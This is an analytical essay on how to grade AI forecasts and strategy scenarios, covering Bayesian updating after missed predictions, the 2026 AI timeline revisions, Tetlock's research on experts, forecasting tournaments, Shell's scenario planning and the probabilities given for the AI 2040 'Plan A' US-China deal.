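Minimal rewriting deserves the most care, because even the smallest change may require others. If China's leader would have mobilized only after seeing an alarming American model, the imagined world must contain that model and whatever security the Americans would have built around it. A theft may be harder in that world than in one where the leader simply changed his mind. Two graders who reason well can therefore still disagree about the theft if they imagine different causes of mobilization.

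A projectable claim should also hold in similar cases, so a grader can look there for some evidence about the branch not taken. If national mobilization leads to more theft, attempts to steal from foreign companies should also have increased after earlier Chinese drives to catch up in other technologies. Finding that pattern would support the scenario's link between mobilization and theft, though an industry is a different kind of target from a set of model weights.

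The criteria are better for identifying weak counterfactuals than for choosing between strong ones. Someone could argue that mobilization would have alarmed the Americans into improving security and so prevented a theft, and that argument might meet all six criteria as easily as the original. When this happens, the grader should give a range of probabilities for the void claim. If the forecast probability falls within that range, the grader can conclude only that the evidence gives no reason to reject it.

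## Deciding how far an early miss should lower trust in the rest

A failed step voids the claims that depended on it. It is also evidence about the author's model, formal or informal, of what leads to what. That evidence can affect claims that didn't depend on the failed step, because the author used the same model to produce them. Bayes' rule shows how much a given miss should count.

### Updating on a miss

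Suppose a reader trusts the author's model and a sceptic's model equally. A step had a 40 percent chance of failing under the author's model and an 80 percent chance under the sceptic's, and it fails. The reader's trust in the author's model should now be:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3

The calculation is easier in odds. The reader starts at 1 to 1 on the author's model against the alternative. The miss was half as likely under the author's model, so the reader ends at 1 to 2. Only the ratio of the two likelihoods changes the reader's trust, so a miss with a 4 percent chance under both models would surprise everyone but leave that trust unchanged.

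If the step had happened, trust in the author's model would have risen to 3/4, because a hit had a 60 percent chance under the author's model and 20 percent under the sceptic's. Before the outcome, the reader gave a miss a 60 percent chance and a hit 40 percent. The average of the two possible trust levels, weighted by those chances, is therefore 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.5, the same as the starting trust. Bayes' rule always gives this equality, so a critic can't fairly count the miss against the author's model if a hit wouldn't have raised their trust in it.

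Lower trust in the author's model changes the probability of a later step only if the sceptic's model gives that step a different probability. Suppose the author thinks governments react quickly to AI, the sceptic thinks they react slowly, and the failed step is China's national push. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Later step | Author's model | Sceptic's model | Reader before the miss | Reader after it |
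| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington forms an oversight committee soon after a leak | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| An AI codes better than any human | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A company releases a dangerous model without outside testing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The miss makes the committee less likely and has no effect on the coding claim. It makes the untested release slightly more likely, because slow governments are less likely to prevent one.

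A miss should barely matter when a chance event outside both models caused it. If an earthquake destroys the chip factories that China's push needed, the push fails whichever model is right, and the earthquake was equally unlikely under both. The claims that needed the push are void, but the reader has learned nothing about how quickly governments react.

A miss matters most when later steps rely on the same mechanism as the step that failed. Suppose a scenario needs AI to speed up AI research at five steps, and a reader is 80 percent confident that this mechanism works. If it works, each step has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 30 percent chance. Before any results, the last four steps have a 53 percent chance of all happening. If the first step fails, confidence in the mechanism drops to 36 percent, and the chance that all four remaining steps happen drops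 to 24 percent.

Several misses can lower trust quickly, but only if they have separate causes. Three independent misses, each half as likely if the author's model is right as if it is wrong, would take the reader from even odds on the model to 1 to 8, or 11 percent. If one mistake caused all three, the probability should still be one third.

The sceptic's model also has to exist before the miss. Anyone can invent a model afterwards that makes the miss certain, so a reader should give such a model little initial trust. If the reader starts with 5 percent trust in that model and 95 percent in the author's, the same miss lowers trust in the author's model only to 88 percent.

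### The forecast that gave less than 4 percent

The AI Futures Project had a large miss in 2026. It was odd because events moved away from the team's latest forecasts and towards its old scenario. In December 2025 the team had replaced the models behind *AI 2027*. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the new model, which put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. A significant reason was that the team now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

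Its forecasts then moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected. He had also cut his estimate of the task length an AI must handle to qualify, from three years of human work to one, after a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. The dates barely moved in August, and the team wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it felt "somewhat more confident".

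Then METR's November report implied a speed-up of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues had given that less than a 4 percent chance, even in their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's from August.

The original scenario did better on this point, since it had AI giving a large boost to research by the end of 2026, though its authors didn't necessarily think such a boost was likely. Alexander's label, "an 80th percentile fast scenario", implies that they saw about a 20 percent chance of progress this fast or faster. If they would have given the research boost the same probability, the November figure was at least five times as likely under their 2025 view as under their August 2026 view.

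That ratio assumes METR's estimate is correct, but METR itself would not have been surprised by much lower or higher figures. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80 percent of the time if the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and 15 percent of the time if it was lower. The chance of such a report is then:

- under the August 2026 view, 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.15 = 0.18
- under the 2025 view, 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.28

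The ratio falls from 5 to about 1.6. The 80 and 15 percent figures are guesses, but any uncertainty of this kind weakens the evidence. Although the forecast of less than 4 percent was probably bad, a reader should be slower to abandon the August model than if they went by the headline number alone.

Lifland and colleagues explored two kinds of tentative explanation, wrong parameter values and a wrong model structure. One parameter that may be wrong is AI's *research taste*, its judgment about which experiments are worth running. In the model runs that matched METR's figure, it was usually higher in September 2026 than in their simpler extrapolation, and in the median case it equalled that of a median researcher. They also inferred that each extra point on an index of AI capabilities must recently have added more to research speed than earlier points did.

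How much of the model the team can keep depends on which of these explanations is right. If AI acquired good research taste early, the team can correct one number and keep most of the rest. If the relationship between capability and research speed is changing, every forecast that relies on the old relationship is in doubt, including those for later milestones. In either case, the December judgment that AI would help less before full automation now looks like a mistake.

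The surprise may not affect every later step. In the team's model, faster AI research automatically brings forward both the Superhuman AI Researcher and AI that beats top experts in every field. Anyone who shares Tadepalli's doubts about the link between the two can accept METR's whole report and change only the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher. Mowshowitz put the chance of such a researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worried that some people had begun to treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline.

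He also complained that many of the November revisions looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously", since the companies had been describing this acceleration for months. A rough check is whether the revisions keep going in the same direction, because a forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. The team's April, August and November revisions all moved the dates earlier, but three revisions would all go the same way about a quarter of the time even if each direction was equally likely. The run is too short to show that the team had been updating too slowly.

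### How much experts revise their beliefs

Most forecasters who miss don't revise their beliefs as much as Bayes' rule requires. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far they should have under the rule, given the probabilities they had stated beforehand. According to LeCompte, hedgehogs, the experts with one big theory, made 19 percent of the required change when they were wrong and 80 percent when they were right. Foxes, who drew on many ideas, made 59 percent when wrong and 60 percent when right. Some hedgehogs became more confident after a miss.

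The gap between 19 and 80 percent has a strange effect over time. Suppose experts of both kinds initially trust their own model and a sceptic's equally, and face the same step as before. If the sceptic is right, the step fails 80 percent of the time. The table shows how each expert's trust in their own model would change, in percentage points.

| | After a miss | After a hit | Average change if the sceptic is right |
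| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes' rule | −16.7 | +25.0 | −8.3 |
| Fox | −9.8 | +15.0 | −4.9 |
| Hedgehog | −3.2 | +20.0 | +1.5 |

The hedgehog's model is wrong and misses four times out of five, but on average the hedgehog ends up trusting it more. The fox adjusts in the right direction, but only a little over half as far as the evidence warrants. Tetlock's percentages are averages over many experts and questions, so an individual author may not follow the pattern in either row.

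Tetlock also found, as LeCompte reports, that experts held evidence that confirmed their views to a lower standard than evidence against them. A revision is therefore better evidence of open-mindedness when it goes against the author's earlier views. The *AI 2027* team accepted METR's figure within days, but the figure supported a story they had already published. The December revision is better evidence because it moved their forecast years away from that story, even though it now seems to have been a mistake.

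### Testing the excuses

Experts whose forecasts fail tend to explain why the miss shouldn't count. Tetlock sorted these explanations into seven *belief-system defences*, and hedgehogs relied on them more. Each defence can be fair, but people use them only when they need to excuse a miss, so most of the tests below check whether the expert would accept the same reasoning when it counts against them.

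| Defence | When it is fair | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test was invalid because the condition was not met | The author stated the condition in advance | Void the hits that shared the condition |
| An outside shock intervened | The shock was equally unlikely under rival models | Check whether rivals' forecasts failed for the same reason |
| It almost happened | A small, identifiable event decided the outcome | Take credit away from hits that almost failed |
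| The timing was off | The forecast included a limit on delay | Give rivals the same allowance |
| Nobody could have predicted it | Other forecasters did no better | See whether the author becomes less confident about the open claims |
| It was the right mistake to make | The author said beforehand that the warning erred on the safe side | Ask for the author's plain probability as well |
| It was bad luck | The stated probability left room for a miss | Count such misses across the author's whole record |

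An author who says the condition was not met is often right, which is why called-off bets are refunded. But the refund rule cancels wins as well as losses, so the A-B-C scenario gets no credit for the takeover that happened without automation.

The claim that something "almost happened" is harder to judge because it depends on a counterfactual. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts rejected claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened their theory of the past, but welcomed such claims when they helped defend a failed forecast. The effect was strongest among experts with a high need for closure and simplicity.

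Giving credit for near misses raises an author's score, but discounting narrow hits in the same way can remove most of the gain. Suppose an author makes ten claims and gets four right. Three of the six misses were close, and two of the four hits were narrow. Half credit for the near misses raises the score from 4 to 5.5, and halving the credit for the narrow hits lowers it to 4.5. When Tetlock gave his experts credit for near misses, it helped the hedgehogs catch up with the foxes, since the hedgehogs had more misses to excuse. But LeCompte notes that only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap, and that experts tended not to allow their rivals the same defence.

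When an author excuses a miss by saying "the timing was off", the grader should check what the sceptic predicted. An event that comes two years late raises trust in the author's model if the sceptic said it would never happen, but it counts in the sceptic's favour if the sceptic predicted the later date. An author who describes every late arrival as a vindication is usually imagining a sceptic who said "never".

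The "right mistake" defence is reasonable for someone whose job is to warn. If ignoring a flood would do ten times as much harm as a needless evacuation, officials should evacuate a town even when the chance of a flood is only 20 percent, though most such evacuations will prove unnecessary. Evacuating is a good decision, but putting the chance of a flood at 80 percent would still be a bad forecast. *AI 2027* can't easily use this defence, because its stated aim is accuracy.

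Bad luck is the easiest excuse to check with numbers. If five independent steps each had an 80 percent chance of happening, one miss would be unsurprising, but all five would fail only about once in 3,000 tries. Tetlock's experts remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been, so a grader should rely only on probabilities that the author wrote down at the time.

### Whether early accuracy carries over

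Even an honest forecaster with a good early record may be a poor guide to the later steps. Tetlock found, encouragingly, that people who did better on short-term forecasts also did better on long-term ones and on subjects outside their own field. But even his long-term questions came due within a study of about twenty years, and they were about politics and economics, where the status quo was usually a good bet. His findings may not apply to the last chapters of *AI 2027*, which describe a world with no precedent.

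The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed partly to address this problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier questions, and the rest were mostly specialists in AI and other threats to humanity. They answered 172 questions, some due within a few years and others not until 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the two groups' answers to those 38.

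Both groups badly underestimated AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
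| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability. If the four outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But rapid progress in language models drove all four, so it is safer to count them as closer to one test, with a ratio of about 3 to 1.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A good score on such questions gives little reason to trust someone's forecast of a sudden break with the past, which is mostly what *AI 2027* is about.

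The institute then asked whether people with better short-run scores had different views about long-run dangers. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Because the more and less accurate forecasters held similar views about the long run, short-run scores can't be used to settle who is right. Short-run accuracy may still carry over to the forecasts for 2100, which nobody can score yet.

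The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 percent. The experts had also expected faster AI progress, but a follow-up survey that Hadshar describes suggests that this explains little of the gap. Among the people who answered it, superforecasters had put the risk at 0.225 percent, and raised it to 1 percent when told to assume AGI by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent. With AGI assumed, the experts' figure was still six times as high, compared with about nine times before. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after AGI arrives, and early results such as a mathematics test in 2025 provide almost no evidence about that.

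The tournament also rewarded people for predicting each other's long-run forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Hadshar notes that skill at reciprocal scoring correlates with short-range accuracy, but nobody knows whether it also correlates with accuracy over decades. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

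The survey of predictions for 2025 that AI Futures Project had compared with its scenario shows the same lack of separation over a single year. Epoch AI analysed the answers from 421 people, most of whom had some background in AI. Their median forecasts were almost exact on a benchmark of open-ended machine learning problems and one of very hard mathematics, but about 20 points too low on a hacking benchmark. Those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

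Epoch AI gives a good reason why early results may not help a reader choose between a fast scenario and a slow one. Some people expect human-level AI to take decades because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly. Others expect it to take decades even though they think scores will rise fast, because they consider benchmarks a poor measure of real work. This second group can predict next year's scores as well as anyone who writes a fast scenario. Their forecast and the fast scenario assign the same probability to the early steps, so by Bayes' rule no result on those steps can shift a reader's trust from one to the other.

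More recent results do separate forecasters somewhat. In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. This supports people who expected fast progress, at least on the pace of AI development. But it covers one unusually fast period, in which anyone who tended to forecast high would have done well, whatever their reasons.

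A reader should therefore look for early steps that use the same mechanism as the later ones and for which the competing models predict different outcomes. In *AI 2027*, these include how much AI speeds up research and how quickly governments respond. High benchmark scores are a weaker test, because many sceptics expected those too. The tournament's next group of questions comes due in 2030, when the last events in *AI 2027* are also supposed to happen, so the results will come too late to help anyone decide whether to believe the scenario's later predictions.

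## Judging scenarios that were written to guide strategy

Many scenarios carry a warning that they are not predictions. In *scenario planning*, companies, armed forces and governments write a set of scenarios, usually three to five, and ask how a plan would fare in each. Grading such a set claim by claim makes little sense, because its writers expect most of the scenarios not to happen. But they also claim that people who work through the scenarios make better decisions, and a grader can test that.

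### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn brought the word "scenario" into strategy in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and end, so that officials who preferred not to think about it would have to consider particular decisions. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points.

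The same book listed 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by the end of the century, and the list was easy to grade. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge it. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, though about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had.

Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, gave the method its best-known defence in two 1985 articles for *Harvard Business Review*. He argued that forecasts fail when managers need them most because they usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today. He saw little use in scenarios that only put a high and a low number on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. To him, a useful set separated what was already bound to happen from what was still open, and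 changed how managers saw their business. He compared events already bound to happen to a flood on the Ganges, which anyone who knows the river can predict will reach the cities downstream within days of heavy rain on its upper reaches.

Wack's flood is a prediction, so the claim that scenario planning predicts nothing doesn't quite fit his method. If planners tell managers that something is bound to happen and it doesn't, they have made an ordinary forecasting error, and a grader can record it.

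A harder objection to the rest of the method is that it can't show that it works if it can't be wrong. Planners can take credit if one of four scenarios happens, and if none does, they can say the purpose was to broaden people's thinking. But a school can measure whether fire drills help, even though drills don't predict fires, by timing how fast the building empties. Scenario planners can meet the same standard if they say beforehand what should improve and by how much.

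### What happened at Shell

Shell's use of the method is its most famous success. In 1972 and 1973 Wack's team warned the company's managors that the era of cheap, plentiful oil was likely to end. The team called the business-as-usual future the "three miracles" scenario because it required several improbable things to happen at once. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and by January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. In the usual story, Shell was ready, reacted faster than its rivals, and rose from one of the weakest of the seven big oil companies to one of the strongest.

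In Wack's more modest account, the 1972 scenarios interested managers but did not change behaviour in much of the company, so his team redesigned them. They had also pointed to 1975, when a price agreement with the producing countries was due for renegotiation, as the obvious date for a break, but the shock came in October 1973. Since refineries and tankers take years to build, Shell could have changed very little by then. Any advantage must have come mostly from reacting faster afterwards, which is much harder to trace to the scenarios.

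Michael Jefferson, Shell's chief economist in the 1970s, disputed parts of the popular account of Shell's scenarios in *Shell scenarios: What really happened in the 1970s* (2012). In *Ghost in a Shell* (2020), the historian Jenny Andersson argued that the company also used its scenarios to influence how outsiders pictured the future of oil. If so, some of them were meant to persuade, and a scenario can persuade without improving anyone's decisions.

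Even if the usual story is right, it covers only one company. Surveys by Robert Linneman and Harold Klein suggested that about half of the largest American firms were using some form of the method by the early 1980s. Suppose 200 firms use the method, it has no effect, and one firm in 20 does outstandingly well in any decade for other reasons. About ten of them will then look like success stories, and few people will write about the other 190.

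### Experiments and surveys

In experiments reported in *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker asked business students for ranges that they thought would contain an uncertain quantity, both before and after they worked through scenarios. On average the ranges got wider, which is probably an improvement, because people's ranges tend to be far too narrow. But anyone can widen a range, so the change is valuable only if it improves the forecast.

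A grader can check this with a scoring rule for ranges. For a 90 percent range, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it, and lower is better. Suppose a student's range for the oil price goes from $60–80 to $50–110. If the price is $100, the score improves from 20 + 20 × 20 = 420 to 60, but if the price is $70, the score worsens from 20 to 60. A grader can't tell from wider ranges alone which of these cases is more typical.

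Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students. They compared scenario planning with more traditional planning tools, which helps rule out the possibility that any structured thinking would have worked as well. Scenario planning improved decision quality and weakened *framing* effects, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same facts are worded as gains or losses. The sample is large for this field, but the participants were students working on an exercise, so nobody could find out how their decisions would have turned out.

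Experienced planners may react differently. In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues asked experts in American freight transport to judge investments before and after using scenarios. The scenarios did not reliably make the experts less confident. Their opinion of an investment rose or fell depending on how well it did in the scenario they had just used, and they came to prefer more flexible options. Advocates of scenario planning would hope for the preference for flexibility, but the shifts in opinion mean that whoever writes the scenarios can steer the experts.

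Evidence on whether scenario planning improves firms' performance is weaker. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001), in *Does scenario planning affect performance?*, reported two exploratory studies of British firms, one of water companies and one of IT consultancies. They found some links between scenario planning and performance, but the pattern was mixed. The water industry had only a few dozen companies to study, and a link in either industry could exist because profitable firms can afford planners.

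René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum (2018) dealt with part of that problem by assessing how well large firms prepared for the future in 2008 and then checking their results in 2015. The best-prepared firms were 33 percent more profitable than average. Because preparation was measured first, it is less likely that the profits paid for it, though good management could still explain both. The measure of preparation also covered much more than scenarios. Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette (2023) reviewed earlier reviews of scenario planning and found that solid evidence of its effectiveness was still scarce, and that researchers use the term for very different methods.

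The average effect of scenario planning is therefore uncertain, but the authors of a particular set can still build a record of their own.

### Whether the set contained what happened

Arie de Geus, a later head of planning at Shell, described a 1984 scenario in which the price of oil fell from $28 a barrel to $15. Managers found this outlandish, but in April 1986 the price was $10. Shell's set of scenarios had included a price collapse, though a smaller one than actually occurred.

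A set of scenarios that includes both a boom and a slump covers almost any outcome, so a hit is impressive only if the set excluded a lot. The UK's Government Office for Science developed five AI scenarios in 2023, ranging from "AI Disappoints" to "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge". In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the office updates them and says it expects the real future to mix elements of each. That is probably true, but if any mixture counts as a hit, no outcome could count against the set.

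The scenarios in *Advanced AI* (2025) are easier to test. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built five scenarios, each with two endings, from nine yes-or-no questions, many with numerical thresholds. One question is whether AI can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold. Another is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.

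Nine such questions have 2^9 = 512 possible combinations of answers. If each of the ten endings gives a definite answer to all nine, the set covers ten combinations, or 2 percent, and an exact match would be striking. If the grader allows one wrong answer, ten well-spaced endings cover 100 combinations, or 20 percent. With two wrong answers allowed, they cover more than half. The grader therefore has to fix the tolerance beforehand, as with a late step. These percentages treat every combination as equally likely, which gives the planners too much credit for a match, because some of the 512 make no sense.

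Graders can also assess the combinations that the planners discarded as inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, since calling a combination implausible is a prediction. For example, the planners ruled out an escalating AI race between the American and Chinese governments without AI that can triple the speed of research, because they thought governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority until then. This judgment was wrong if both governments launch projects of over $10 billion to outpace each other before AI reaches that threshold.

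The planners left out another combination, powerful open models without large-scale misuse, because they thought misuse mattered more to policymakers. They didn't think the combination was unlikely. If that future arrives, it won't be evidence of poor foresight, but a government that had prepared only for the published scenarios would have no plan for it. The planners should record which of the three reasons led them to discard each combination.

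They also considered giving the scenarios probabilities and decided against it, because they wanted readers to take each one seriously. That makes sense in a workshop, but the Centre for Future Generations also argues that governments should pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections. A probability for each ending, plus one for "none of these", would fit that advice and let a grader use the log score.

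When scenarios come without probabilities, a grader can still track which ones remain possible. In "Plateau", from the Centre for Future Generations, AI models still fumble basic reasoning tasks in 2026. By August of that year, the host of a podcast from Lawfare, a law and national security publication, said AI seemed to be solving the hardest problems in mathematics one after another. The opening of "Plateau" therefore looks wrong, but this isn't a fault, since most scenarios in the set have to be wrong.

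Some early measurements can't rule out any of the scenarios. The planners assumed that the computing power used in the largest training run would initially grow 2.5-fold a year in "Plateau" and 3.5-fold a year in "Takeoff", their fastest scenario. After one year the two projections differ by a factor of only 1.4, which is within the uncertainty of most outside estimates. If those rates continued for five years, the factor would be 1.4^5, or 5.4.

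### Whether it changed a decision

A set of scenarios can include the future that actually happens and still be useless if nobody acts on it. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, British departments are supposed to ask how they would meet their objectives in each scenario and to test their plans against unexpected shocks. They could easily record how this affects their decisions by having each team write down its intended decision before the exercise, then its decision afterwards and the reasons for any change.

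Teams also change their minds when they spend a day on anything else, so some should spend the day on an ordinary briefing for comparison. Suppose 9 of 20 teams change a decision after using the scenarios, and 6 of 20 change one after the briefing. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about that size, 15 percentage points, between groups this small. A government would need to combine results from many departments to learn much.

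### Whether the decision was a good one

A changed decision can be worse than the original. One way to compare decisions is by *regret*, the gap between a plan's result in a given world and the result the best available plan would have had there. Suppose there are two plans and three possible worlds, and the forecasters predict the first world.

| | Predicted world | Second world | Third world | Largest regret |
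| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan 1 pays | 10 | 2 | 0 | |
| Plan 2 pays | 6 | 6 | 5 | |
| Regret with plan 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Regret with plan 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Plan 1 is clearly better in the predicted world, but plan 2 is safer because its largest regret is 4, compared with 5 for plan 1. Weighting the outcomes by probability can also favor plan 2. If the predicted world has a 40 percent chance and the other two have 30 percent each, plan 1 averages 4.6 and plan 2 averages 5.7. Forecasters can therefore be right about which world is most likely and still give bad advice if they recommend the plan that suits only that world.

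A known flaw of largest regret is that it depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose someone adds a reckless plan 3 that yields 12 in the predicted world and nothing in the others. The best result in the predicted world is now 12, so plan 2's regret there rises to 6, while plan 1's largest regret is still 5. Plan 1 now looks safer than plan 2, although neither has changed. Planners should publish the list of alternatives before anyone calculates regrets.

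Once one of the worlds has arrived, a grader can calculate the actual regret by using the counterfactual methods for void claims to estimate how well the rejected plan would have done. One result proves little. If the predicted world arrives, plan 2 does worse than plan 1 by 4, but it may still have been the right choice, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down. Over dozens of decisions, though, planners who chose well should have lower total regret than people who simply followed the forecast.

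### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed this approach into a method called *robust decision making*, described in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast. They use a computer model to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions. They then look for what the bad results have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and run the model again.

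Lempert and David Groves (2010) described how this worked for a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall fell sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. A finding like that is a conditional claim with a clear test, and the agency knows which three measurements to watch. But the method can't find a danger that the model leaves out, and most AI strategy has no model as good as those used for water planning.

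The research group Convergence Analysis argues for scenario planning on catastrophic risks from AI, on the grounds that neither experts nor forecasters predict AI reliably. In a large survey, AI researchers' answers changed with the wording of the questions, and in one tournament on AI progress, Metaculus forecasters only narrowly beat chance. The group therefore recommends comparing strategies across several futures, alongside forecasting.

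It also concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone must decide which scenarios are more likely. Planners therefore still need forecasts, but often much less precise ones. In the regret example, if the other two worlds are equally likely, plan 1 does better on average only if the predicted world has a probability above about 53 percent. Two forecasters who put that probability at 20 and 45 percent can therefore both favor plan 2.

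There are too many possible futures to evaluate them all. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that used expert forecasts to help reduce over 15 million combinations of 14 parameters to four scenarios. Convergence Analysis notes that the four can be no more reliable as predictions than those forecasts. For such an exercise to be testable, the researchers would need to publish how each strategy did in each scenario and the probability at which their preferred strategy would change.

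### Scenario scrutiny

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, uses scenarios to test a single plan. It challenges anyone with a proposal for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether each government or company would really act that way given its interests. One of the paper's examples is retraining programmes for displaced workers. These helped in earlier waves of automation, but in a story where AI can do all office work, the writer soon has to say which jobs people are retraining for, and how long it will be before AI can do those too.

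The team describes a draft in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before AI could automate coding. The team then noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and they changed their real policy priorities too. This passes the decision test on a small scale, since the plan before and after and the reason for the change are on record, although the people who changed their minds were the authors themselves.

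The result of testing a proposal against a scenario also depends on the scenario chosen. The team argues that a law making AI companies liable for damage would do little in *AI 2027*, where the critical choice is whether to keep racing China. The same law could matter a lot in a world where the main danger is criminals misusing released models. The team accepts this and says people should then argue about which world is more plausible. A fairer test would use several scenarios, at least one of them written by the proposal's supporters.

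The team acknowledges that writing a detailed story can make its authors overconfident, as Tetlock found when experts worked through scenarios. It still claims that scenario scrutiny reduces confusion more than abstract argument does. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would not be hard. Sixty analysts could receive the same flawed proposal, and half would write a scenario about it while the other half wrote a memo. Reviewers who didn't know which method each analyst had used would then count how many of the proposal's flaws that analyst had found.

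Kokotajlo would like to go further and have opponents try to break plans in war games. He told Lawfare that before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy played a game in which the American side waited to the north and destroyed the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because the Americans weren't supposed to know the fleet was coming, and then lost the real battle in much the same way. This story has the same weakness as the one about Shell, because a planner can't judge how seriously to take such a warning without knowing how many war games have predicted ambushes that never came.

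### *AI 2040* and its recommended path

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project put its own advice through the same test in *AI 2040*, which describes how the United States and China could agree to slow AI down so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two countries track AI chips, pause the training of new models, and then resume it in data centres that each can inspect. The team calls this path "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

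This doesn't exempt the whole document from grading. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that America makes only good choices in the story, but other countries behave as they naturally would and try to thwart America when it serves their interests. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) reports that the authors make the same distinction, recommending that the plan be adopted and predicting the effects that follow.

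| Event in *AI 2040* | Kind of claim | When a grader can score it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 election | Prediction, held with little confidence | In 2028 |
| The US proposes a deal to China in 2029 | Recommendation | Never |
| China accepts | Conditional prediction | If the US makes the proposal |
| Each side is soon confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power | Conditional prediction | If both countries join the deal |
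| The economy grows by about 50% in 2032 | Conditional prediction | If the deal holds |

Most of these claims will probably be void. Hamamoto gives the authors' odds that Plan A will happen as 3 to 15 percent, while Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. On Lawfare's podcast in August, the host said that Kokotajlo had raised his own figure from 15 to 18 percent. At 18 percent, the chance that nobody will score the later chapters is 82 percent.

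The comparison with other plans matters more for the recommendation. Hamamoto reproduces estimates by Lifland, who says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A, a verified deal with China | 72% | 42% |
| Domestic regulation only | 45% | 25% |
| Racing at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% |

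These figures seem to make Plan A the obvious choice, but a president can only propose a deal. Suppose the 42 percent applies only if China agrees and the deal lasts, and that a failed attempt leads back to the race. Proposing the deal then beats domestic regulation only if its chance of success is above 47 percent:

0.42 × q + 0.10 × (1 − q) > 0.25

If the country already has domestic regulation, a failed attempt leaves it with 25 percent instead of 10, and proposing the deal is worthwhile whatever its chance of success. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that one possible regret about the scenario was that almost nothing important happens in it before the deal with China. He now thinks serious regulation at home should probably come first, partly because it would make a deal more likely.

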